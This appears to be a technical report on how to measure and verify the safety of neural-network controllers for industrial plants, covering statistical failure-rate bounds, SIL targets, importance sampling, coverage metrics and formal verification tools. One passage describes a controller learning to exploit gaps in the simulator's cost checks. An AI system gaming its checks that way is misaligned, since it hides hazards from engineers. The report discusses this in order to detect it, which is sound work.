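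The study's own method adds a layer that checks each action before it takes effect. If an action would leave a back-up controller unable to return the vehicle safely to a known safe region, the layer replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. In the study's second task, flying a drone in a loop under a ceiling, removing this layer after training reduced the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to zero. The safety record therefore reflects the network and the layer together. The safety guarantee assumes that the layer has an exact model of how the vehicle or drone moves. Even 10,000 safe runs would not rule out a failure rate of one in 5,000.

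A plant installs one network, so its operators need to know how bad the worst of the ten might be. Networks trained with the same method and data can still differ, because training starts from random numbers. Yun and colleagues summarise the ten networks by the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it can hide a bad network. In the drone task, the large-penalty method had an interquartile mean of 100 per cent safe runs, although only 99.9 per cent of all its runs were safe. If the roughly ten unsafe runs all came from one network, that network would break the limit in about 1 per cent of its runs.

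Belouadah and colleagues use the interquartile mean to summarize cost across five networks per method. If four networks had an average cost of 20 and the fifth had 200, the interquartile mean would be 20, below their budget of 25, while the ordinary mean would be 56. The highest cost among the networks would show that one of them had far exceeded the budget.

A small number of networks can also produce similar results by chance. Tomilin and colleagues trained 20 networks with each method on each of their easiest tasks. The average margin of error was about 90 per cent of the mean with two networks and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, though, the margin was narrower with the first three networks than with all 20, because those three happened to produce similar results.

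### Costs that have guided training

A low cost is weaker evidence of safety once a training method has used that cost to adjust the network. Lagrangian methods push the average cost towards the budget, whatever the budget is. On a four-legged robot task with a budget of 25, Belouadah and colleagues' method and two similar ones finished with costs of 24.5, 24.5 and 24.3. These results come from the last 100 rounds of training and use the same average cost that sets the Lagrange multiplier λ. They show that adjusting λ worked, but a budget of 35 would probably have produced costs near 35.

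A controller can also learn to exploit gaps in how the simulator calculates cost. In one robot-arm task in *CRAX*, the simulator detects contact with a hazard by checking a limited set of points along the arm. A network could learn positions in which the arm touches a small hazard between two of those points, and its cost would be zero. Similarly, a cost based on one thermometer would not discourage a controller from creating a hot spot elsewhere in a reactor. Engineers can look for such behaviour with a check not used in training, such as more closely spaced points or a second simulated thermometer.

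The cost during training can differ greatly from the cost afterwards. Ramanujam and colleagues flag a difference only if it exceeds both 100 units and 30 per cent, except where the training cost is close to zero. P3O showed a difference this large in four of their eight cases. The 100-unit threshold is four times the budget of 25, which is the most cost the controller may incur.

Choosing the best of several networks makes average costs look too low, just as it does violation counts. Suppose 20 networks all have a true average cost of 30, over a budget of 25, and their cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15. An engineer tests each on ten runs and picks the one with the lowest average, which will typically be about 21 and appear to meet the budget. Another 1,000 runs of the chosen network would give an average close to 30, with a standard error of about 0.5. The final test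 should therefore use new runs, not those used to choose the network or to tune the training method.

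## Estimating failure rates from tests

The final test of a chosen controller often produces no failures. The failure rate engineers can claim then depends on how many runs they have, and demonstrating the low rates that industry requires takes a great many.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a controller fails in each run with an unknown probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

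(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 runs without a failure, and 0.01 per cent after 30,000. For a controller that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give a limit of 3/t on λ.

The table applies this to the highest rate of dangerous failures that each safety integrity level (SIL) allows.

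| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean hours needed | Time on one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ per hour (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A controller outside the protection system needs no SIL, but testing it takes a similar amount of time. In the cooling example, the plant could tolerate 0.1 demands a year on its trip, and confirming that rate would take 30 years without a demand.

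A good controller can also fail such a test. If its true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, half the SIL 1 limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 474,000 hours to support the same claim, because the upper limit after one failure is 4.74/t. Engineers have to choose the plan before the test starts. If they retrain the network after a failure, the count of test hours goes back to zero, since the retrained network may behave differently in any situation.

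### From simulated runs to a rate per hour

Suppose a controller completes 10,000 simulated runs of ten hours each without a failure. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is then 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent per run. Dividing by ten hours gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is three times the SIL 1 limit. Another 20,000 runs without a failure would lower the estimate to the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

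This conversion assumes that the runs are independent samples of the plant's operating conditions. If the engineers made the 10,000 runs from only 100 weather records, and failures depended entirely on the weather, they would have 100 independent tests. The limit would then be 3 per cent per run, a hundred times higher.

The hourly figure also assumes that the risk is the same in every hour. If failures can happen only during start-up, the test supports an upper limit of 0.03 per cent per start-up. For a plant that starts twice a year and otherwise runs continuously, that is at most 0.0006 failures a year, compared with 0.26 from the hourly figure. The hourly figure can also be too low, because ten-hour runs miss slow failures, such as a cooling tower that takes six weeks to clog.

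Finally, the simulator has to reproduce the failures and the test program has to recognise them. If the simulator leaves out a sensor fault that causes one dangerous failure every 20,000 hours, the real rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is too low.

### The 1993 arguments against testing alone

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why testing cannot confirm the lowest failure rates. It considers software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

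They then examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In their example, a program still failed on 0.08 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Another approach is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each is wrong on one input in a million and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Three networks trained on the same plant data would probably share errors too, since that data would be missing the same situations for all three.

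Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a controller has run for a year without failure, the chance of another failure-free year is only 50 per cent. After 300,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further failure-free year is 97 per cent. An even chance of running 10⁹ hours without failure requires either 10⁹ failure-free hours first or strong reasons for confidence before the test.

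Such reasons are hard to find. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all of them good enough. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected probability that the next product is good enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini also show how slowly debugging improves reliability. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They accept that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

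The strictest form of the argument doesn't cover most industrial targets. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate, a range that includes SIL 1 and SIL 2. They accept that testing can demonstrate even ultrareliability in a slow system if the tests run much faster than real time, although they expect each test of a slow system to take longer. With a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, 100 computers could complete the 3 million test hours for SIL 2 in 30 hours.

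Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computing had eased the statistical problem. Doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each result is correct, then become more important. If an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator omits a dangerous failure mode, clean runs alone cannot justify more than about 90 per cent confidence in a claim that depends on the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

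According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The simplest solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that prohibit assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Adding a separate trip also reduces the reliability required of a learned controller.

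### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a controller before the final test, perhaps from similar controllers or a partial proof. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, and few people could defend one in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claimed failure rate.

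In a simple version, an assessor has prior confidence c that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value b. The worst case puts probability c exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean runs, this leaves

confidence = c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in at most one run in 10,000, and has some prior confidence that it fails in at most one in 100,000.

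| Prior confidence in the stricter figure | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The zero-failure bound uses no stated prior and requires 30,000 runs to support the same claim. Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the number of runs by almost three-quarters, but when the evidence is weak, the conservative method requires more runs than the zero-failure bound. If ε and b are equal, testing adds nothing, because the worst case contains only failure rates that can't be distinguished by testing.

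If one test run fails, the worst case would put the 90 per cent at a failure probability of zero, which the failure has ruled out, so the confidence would fall to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a lowest plausible failure probability. If that minimum is one in a million, one failure raises the number of runs needed from 8,300 to about 54,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies conservative methods to nuclear safety and self-driving vehicles, and also finds that each extra failure greatly increases the testing required. When test results may be correlated, an assessor also needs a minimum level of prior confidence. Below that level, even favourable results eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough. This can happen because an unreliable system whose successes come in clusters could also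 produce a long run without failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

More recent work extends the method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which a plant owner may find easier to use than a limit on the failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a self-driving vehicle's planned movements and can step in. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous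 movement. The paper shows that if the log records only that a failure occurred, even a seemingly cautious use of the data can make the monitor look safer than it is.

The same problem would arise in a plant with a back-up controller. If the back-up takes over at 47 °C and the water stays below 55 °C, the log doesn't show whether the learned controller would have kept it below 55 °C on its own. Salako and Muhammad suggest simulating what would have happened without the intervention, but the result then depends on the simulator again.

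### Importance sampling

Engineers can use a simulator to make rare failures happen often enough to count. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the relative error of ordinary random sampling as 1/√(np), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure probability. With ordinary sampling, engineers need around 100 failures, and so 10 million runs, to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10 per cent.

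Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one less weight:

estimated p = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Fᵢ, with wᵢ = (real probability of situation i) / (probability of drawing it in the test)

Suppose a pump fails in one run out of 10,000, and the controller lets the reactor overheat in 30 per cent of those runs and in no others. The true probability of overheating is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run, and an ordinary test of 10,000 runs has a 74 per cent chance of containing no overheating. If the engineers make the pump fail in half of the 10,000 runs, they will see about 1,500 cases of overheating. They give each of these runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, count every other run as 0, and average over all the runs. The estimate is again about 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 2.4 per cent of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about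 59 million runs for the same precision.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of pump failures and on whether the engineers have included every important cause of failure. If stuck valves are just as dangerous but never appear in the test, the estimate will be too low and its small standard error will be misleading. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that importance sampling can fail in this way when the test distribution does not cover the real one.

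Engineers can guard against such gaps by drawing some runs from the real distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, take a share α of their runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from normal conditions. No run can then have a weight above 1/(1 − α), which lets them calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from a finite number of runs:

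limit = m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

Here m is the average weighted result, V its variance between runs, N the number of runs and 1 − β the confidence. The test case was a simulated car that has to brake behind another. A simplified model, which assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², had identified starting conditions from which the car should be able to stop. The simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s², so some of those conditions led to a collision. The gap between the new limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the standard binomial limit shrank only at about 1/√N.

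This guarantee is less helpful for very rare failures. With α = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about 17/N, so the limit can't fall below that even if the test finds no failures. Showing a probability below 10⁻⁵ would take at least 1.7 million runs, compared with 300,000 failure-free runs under the ordinary zero-failure bound. Importance sampling can still produce a precise estimate from far fewer runs, but the guarantee benefits less. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it could be applied to a neural network, although the study doesn't test one from a plant.

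### Searching for failures

A directed search looks for individual failures without estimating how often they occur. An optimisation program might adjust the weather, the heat load and the moment of a pump failure to bring the water as close to 60 °C as possible. One failure found this way disproves a claim that the controller never fails. A search that finds no failures provides no upper limit on p, because it didn't sample the operating conditions. Dietrich and colleagues note that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

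One search method maps the region of starting conditions where failures occur. A statistical model predicts whether each starting condition will lead to failure, and the program mostly tests conditions near the predicted boundary between failure and success, where the model is least certain. The importance sampler then draws its extra runs from the resulting region.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar idea to improve learned robot controllers. They train a small network to predict which situations will lead to failure, collect more training data from those situations and train a specialist controller on that data. In most of their tests, the system switches to the specialist when the predicted risk is high. The failure rate fell by 59 to 67 per cent for walking and handling tasks, and by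 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images.

Those gains are useful, but each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below, so even a 67 per cent reduction covers only about half the distance between two levels on a logarithmic scale. He and colleagues describe the predicted risk as a ranking score. It isn't a probability, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that three runs in ten will fail.

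Concentrating on rare failures can also make a controller worse in normal operation. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification task. When they trained on ten kinds of exception instead of one, accuracy on the nine added kinds rose from 45 to 77 per cent. But this left room for only one kind of normal case instead of ten, and accuracy on normal cases fell from 92 to 71 per cent.

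### From test conditions to operating conditions

The same kind of weighting can adapt a finished test to new operating conditions. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, a study from the functional safety company exida and two American universities, including Johns Hopkins, tried this with a simulated robot. They define three indicators:

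- "ML Dependability" (D) is the probability that the network completes its task without causing harm.
- "Task Undependability" (Uᵀ) is the probability of a task failure.
- "Harmful Undependability" (Uᴴ) is the probability of a harmful failure, even if the network also completes the task.

The three add up to 1. To predict them for new conditions, O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible situations into regions and take the same weighted average as for simulated limit violations:

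Uᴴ ≈ Σ P(d) × h(d) / n(d)

P(d) is the probability of being in region d during operation, n(d) is the number of tests in that region, and h(d) is the number of those tests that caused harm. Replacing h(d) with the number of task failures or successes gives the other two indicators.

In the simulation, a robot had to reach a goal up to 50 inches ahead while an obstacle crossed its path. Every second for 100 seconds, a small network moved it 5 inches forward or back. The researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, with 30 points for reaching the goal and a 50-point penalty for a collision. They then ran 100,000 tests in which the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal varied uniformly.

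All the task failures happened when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches a second or less. The robot had learned to wait for it to pass and ran out of time. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so the researchers added what they call a safety function, which caps the goal distance given to the network at 37.97 inches. The robot keeps moving after it reaches this false, nearer goal and can still reach the real one. They tested the change on 100,000 new situations.

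| Result | Network alone | With safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

Harmful failures fell by a factor of about 700, and successes rose because the robot now waited for the obstacle more often. Task failures became slightly more common, which a plant would usually accept in exchange for fewer harmful failures. The collision penalty used in training had guaranteed little, since the network collided in one run out of 18 even though the penalty was larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

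To test the predictions, the researchers divided the situations into 1,000 regions and chose four new sets of operating conditions. In one set, the goal was always between 30 and 50 inches away. Forty per cent of the original tests used those distances, and these tests included all the collisions, so the formula predicts harm in about 5.47/0.4 = 13.7 per cent of runs. Across all four sets, the predictions for the three indicators were within two percentage points of the results from another 100,000 runs per set.

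An error of two percentage points is acceptable for comparing conditions in which a robot fails in 5 or 14 per cent of runs, but it is far too large for industrial safety targets. At 36 runs an hour, it amounts to 0.72 failures an hour, which is 72,000 times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour. The error might be much smaller where failures are rare, but the study does not establish that.

The improved robot's collision rate is also far above that limit. Its 0.007 per cent corresponds to 7 collisions in 100,000 runs, a count with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.003 to 0.014 per cent. At 36 runs an hour, a rate of 0.007 per cent is about one collision every 400 hours, roughly 250 times the SIL 1 rate.

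Another weakness is how the formula treats regions with no failures. The 100,000 tests average about 100 per region. If a robot worked entirely in one region with 100 clean tests, the formula would predict no harm, although under the zero-failure bound, harm could occur in up to 3 per cent of runs. O'Brien and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work, but a plant would need them before it could rely on the prediction.

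The method also assumes that engineers know how often each region occurs and have measured every variable that affects the outcome. Dividing each of three variables into ten ranges makes 1,000 regions, but doing the same with ten variables would make 10 billion, most of which would contain no tests. The estimate can be wrong even for a well-tested region. The collisions began at 38.47 inches, inside a region that ran from 35 to 40, so the formula would predict collisions for a robot whose goals were all between 35 and 38 inches away, even though none occurred at those distances.

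### Test coverage

Coverage indicators describe how much of the plant's range of operating conditions, or of the network's internals, a set of tests has reached. Coverage of the internals is much easier to measure.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes indicators of both kinds for self-driving cars. Its scenario coverage is a form of the pairwise coverage that ISO/IEC suggests. With three types of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, there are 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs of conditions. A test on a sunny, straight stone road and another on a rainy, curving tarmac road cover three different pairs each, or 6 of the 21 (29 per cent). Someone has to choose the conditions and label every test with them.

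Neuron coverage needs no such work, because a program runs the tests and measures the share of neurons that become active at least once. Cheng and colleagues criticise this indicator because the activation of one neuron usually has little connection with the network's output. They propose counting the on-off patterns of pairs or larger groups of neurons instead. In a layer of 256 neurons, a program can check all 130,560 patterns for pairs, but not the 2²⁵⁶ patterns for the whole layer.

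The two-neuron cooling controller from earlier shows how little we may learn from either version. One neuron becomes active above 30 °C and the other above 40 °C, so a single test at 41 °C gives 100 per cent neuron coverage without including a failed fan, a stuck thermometer or water at 55 °C. Counting pairs gives four patterns, but the second neuron can never be active without the first, so no test set could score above 75 per cent. A low score might therefore reflect how the network is built, and tests can miss the plant's hazards even when the score is high.

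Scenario coverage is a more relevant measure, but it counts every pair equally. A test set could include 20 of the 21 pairs and score 95 per cent even if the missing pair occurred every other day. The share of operating time spent in situations that the tests cover is more useful for a plant. This share also limits how low a failure rate the tests can support. If the tested situations make up 99.9 per cent of a plant's batches, the controller might fail in all the others, so no number of clean runs in the tested situations can show a failure probability below 0.1 per cent.

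## Indicators obtained by formal verification

A controller can pass a long series of tests and still fail in a situation that nobody tested. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a claim holds for every case in a stated range, such as every water temperature from 45 °C to 55 °C. If the claim is false, the verification tool may find a counterexample, which is a case where the claim fails. Often the tool runs out of time or precision and can't determine whether the claim is true.

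### Quantities that a proof can provide

The examples in the table use a small controller for the cooling water. It raises the fan speed by five percentage points per degree above 30 °C and reaches full speed at 50 °C:

u = 5 × max(0, T − 30) − 5 × max(0, T − 50)

| Indicator | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | Lowest and highest action the network can choose over an input range | 75–100% fan speed for water at 45–55 °C |
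| Robustness radius | Largest input change that provably cannot alter the output by more than a set amount | 2 K at 40 °C, for a change of 10 points in fan speed |
| Proven volume | Share of permitted starting states from which the plant provably stays safe | 34–38 °C out of 30–50 °C, or 20% |
| Proven horizon | Number of steps ahead that the proof covers | 6 steps of one minute |
| Temporal margin | Smallest distance by which a requirement over time provably holds | 1 K below the 60 °C limit during those 6 minutes |

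The temporal margin depends on the kind of requirement. A limit that must hold at all times is judged at the worst moment, and a state that the plant must reach at least once is judged at the best moment:

Margin of "never above 60 °C" = min over t of (60 − Tₜ)

Margin of "at or below 40 °C at some point within 30 minutes" = max over t ≤ 30 of (40 − Tₜ)

The tool computes a lower bound on this margin across all starting states and disturbances, and a positive bound proves that the plant meets the requirement. If a plant has several requirements, the indicator is the smallest of their margins. To compare margins in different units, engineers must first decide, for example, how many kelvins of temperature to treat as equivalent to one bar of pressure.

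Fink and colleagues explain that most tools work on a local problem, proving a property for small changes around one input. The robustness radius comes from such proofs. Fink and colleagues list ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks, among the few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical uses. These standards recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

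A controller can be robust without being safe. One that keeps the fan off at every temperature has an unlimited robustness radius, because no sensor error can change its output. A small radius does not necessarily indicate a hazard either, since any controller that switches between operating modes must have a radius of almost zero at inputs near the switching point.

Researchers have long tried to attach probabilities to such results. Some methods sample the inputs and derive a guarantee from the outputs, and others pass a whole probability distribution through the network's layers. Randomised smoothing (2019) makes a classifier provably more robust by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Another method combines a robustness radius directly with a noise model. If the radius is 1.5 K and the thermometer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, 99.73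 per cent of readings fall within the radius. At one reading every ten seconds, the proof would not cover about 23 readings a day.

### Proofs about the network alone

Bound propagation carries a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. For water between 45 °C and 55 °C, the first neuron of the small controller outputs between 15 and 25, and the second between 0 and 5. Combining these ranges gives a fan speed between 5 × 15 − 5 × 5 = 50 per cent and 5 × 25 − 5 × 0 = 125 per cent. The true range is 75 to 100 per cent. The calculated upper bound is too high because it pairs the first neuron's highest output with the second's lowest, which occur at different temperatures.

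The result is sound, meaning it includes every speed the network can output, but it is too loose to prove that the speed never exceeds 100 per cent. Branch and bound tightens it by splitting the problem at 50 °C. Below that temperature the second neuron is off, so the range is 75 to 100 per cent. Above it both neurons are on, and a tool that keeps their formulas can calculate that the speed, 5(T − 30) − 5(T − 50), is always 100 per cent.

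Constraint solving turns the whole network into equations and inequalities. For a neuron with input a, known to lie between l (below zero) and m (above zero), the output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ m × d, z ≤ a − l × (1 − d), where d is 0 or 1

These constraints force z to equal a when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0. The solver searches for an input that satisfies every constraint but violates the claim. If no such input exists, the claim is true. The search is difficult because a network with 32 such neurons has up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) on-off patterns, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

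The best tools combine these methods and, according to Fink and colleagues, have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of neurons. A direct search for counterexamples works on even larger networks, but it can only disprove a claim.

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The organisers scheduled the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to the *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* website.

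A tool's score is a poor measure of how much it can prove. Scores are rescaled so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, whether it solved every problem or only a few. Before this rescaling, a correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and an undecided one earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score if its guesses are right more than 94 per cent of the time, but plant operators would much prefer "undecided" to a one-in-twenty chance of a false proof.

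The organisers also don't generally know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

### The CERN cooling tower

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2023) verifies a neural network for a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates a model predictive controller (MPC) that chooses the tower's operating mode and fan speed. An MPC can need more memory and computing power than is available on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the type of rugged computer that runs much of industry's control software.

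The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons and receives three temperatures. It selects ventilation (the fan cools sprayed water), showering (water is sprayed with the fan off) or bypass. The network was a preliminary version that CERN did not intend to install.

The researchers compared three tools:

- PLCverif checks the PLC program itself. It translates the program for a model checker called CBMC, which explores every possible run up to a set number of loop repetitions.
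- Z3 is a general constraint solver.
- nnenum is a specialised verifier for neural networks.

Six properties were checked. The first two rows of the table show averages over several checks. A dash means that the tool could not handle the property.

| Property | Meaning of a counterexample | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode is reachable | The mode can occur, as intended | 4,932 s | 454 s | < 1 s | Yes |
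| Each fan-speed range is reachable | The range can occur, as intended | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | < 1 s | Yes |
| Fan runs at 60–100% in ventilation mode | Fault | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | – | Yes |
| Ventilation continues if all temperatures rise | Unexpected behaviour | 144 s | 727 s | < 1 s | Yes |
| Mode scores never become negative | Numerical overflow | 11 s | – | – | No |
| Small input changes leave the mode unchanged | Border between two modes | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | – | Yes |

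The number of counterexamples would be a misleading indicator of safety here. The tools found counterexamples to five of the six properties, but the engineers wanted them for the first two, because if the network could never choose ventilation, the third property would hold automatically and its proof would be uninformative.

For the fan-speed limit, a counterexample is a fault, but finding one doesn't show how common the fault is. It might affect one combination of temperatures or half of them. The share of operating time in which the network breaks the rule would be a better indicator.

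Exhaustive testing could help supply that share. The researchers allowed one decimal place for each temperature, which gave 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Testing all of them took 288 seconds, less time than PLCverif or Z3 needed for most individual properties. This works only for very few inputs. If each additional input had 100 possible values, testing would take eight hours with four inputs, 33 days with five and nine years with six.

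PLCverif was the slowest tool on most properties, but it checked the code that would run in the plant. To use nnenum, the researchers had to translate the network by hand, split it into separate networks for mode and fan speed, and leave out the final step that turns the mode scores into probabilities. Errors in this translation could mean that a proof does not apply to the installed controller. The researchers recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, then a network verifier, and replaying the counterexamples in a simulator.

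The paper's printed instruction for the fan-speed check lacks the word "NOT" that appears in the other five. Read literally, it means that the tower is always in ventilation mode with a forbidden fan speed, so any normal situation would be a counterexample. This may be only a misprint, because the researchers also replayed a counterexample in a PLC simulator and concluded that the fan-speed fault was real. The code is public as *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), so others can check which instruction the tool ran.

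The text also credits nnenum with finding that counterexample, but the results table lists the property as one nnenum could not verify. The table is more plausible because the property involves both mode and fan speed, and nnenum could handle only one output at a time.

The study covers a small part of what a plant operator would need to know. The first temperature ranged only from 20 to 25 °C, and the other two ranges were 4 and 13 degrees wide. All six properties concern the network's output, and none limits the water temperature over time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left such closed-loop properties to future work.

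### Proofs about the whole loop

A proof about the water temperature needs a model of the plant. Suppose that the heat load warms the water by q degrees a minute, where q is between 2 and 4, and each percentage point of fan speed cools it by 0.1 degrees a minute:

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + q − 0.1 × u(Tₜ)

Reachability analysis calculates the states the plant could reach after each step. If the water starts between 34 °C and 38 °C, the small controller sets the fan speed between 20 and 40 per cent. Simple bound propagation then puts the next temperature between 34 + 2 − 4 = 32 °C and 38 + 4 − 2 = 40 °C. Repeating the calculation, with negative fan speeds counted as zero, gives upper bounds of 43, 47, 51, 55, 59 and 63 °C for minutes two to seven. The proof therefore holds for six minutes, when the upper bound is 1 K below the 60 °C limit, and fails in the seventh.

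The water never leaves its starting range of 34 °C to 38 °C. Between 30 °C and 50 °C, inserting the controller's formula into the plant model gives Tₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × Tₜ + 15 + q, which maps the starting range exactly onto itself. The simple calculation missed this because it combined the hottest water with the slowest fan. A short proven horizon or a small margin can therefore come from an imprecise tool, even if the controller is safe.

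More advanced tools keep track of how the variables depend on one another. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks, which include cars, aircraft and pendulums but no process plants. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Proven | Proven | Disproven | Proven |
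| Quadrotor drone | Proven in 33 s | Proven in 3,466 s | No result | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | No result | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proven in 412 s | Proven in 135 s | No result | Not proven |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proven in 2 s | Proven in 22 s | Proven in 33 s | Proven in 8 s |

An undecided result is not evidence of danger. In simulations, the docking spacecraft seemed to behave correctly, but the calculated sets grew too large for the verifier to prove it. Training can make a proof much easier. In the navigation results, CORA verified the robust network, which was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the standard one.

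The tools gave opposite results for the pendulum because they modelled the controller's timing differently. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and they proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled continuous updates, under which the same network fails. The model used to verify a plant's controller must therefore match the timing of the PLC.

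A system marked as verified in a results table may also have been proven safe for only a small fraction of the original starting volume. CORA verified a pole balanced on a cart only after its developers had shrunk the starting range to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which left 2.6 per cent (0.4⁴) of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the drone's behaviour only from a starting range one-hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or one trillionth of the volume.

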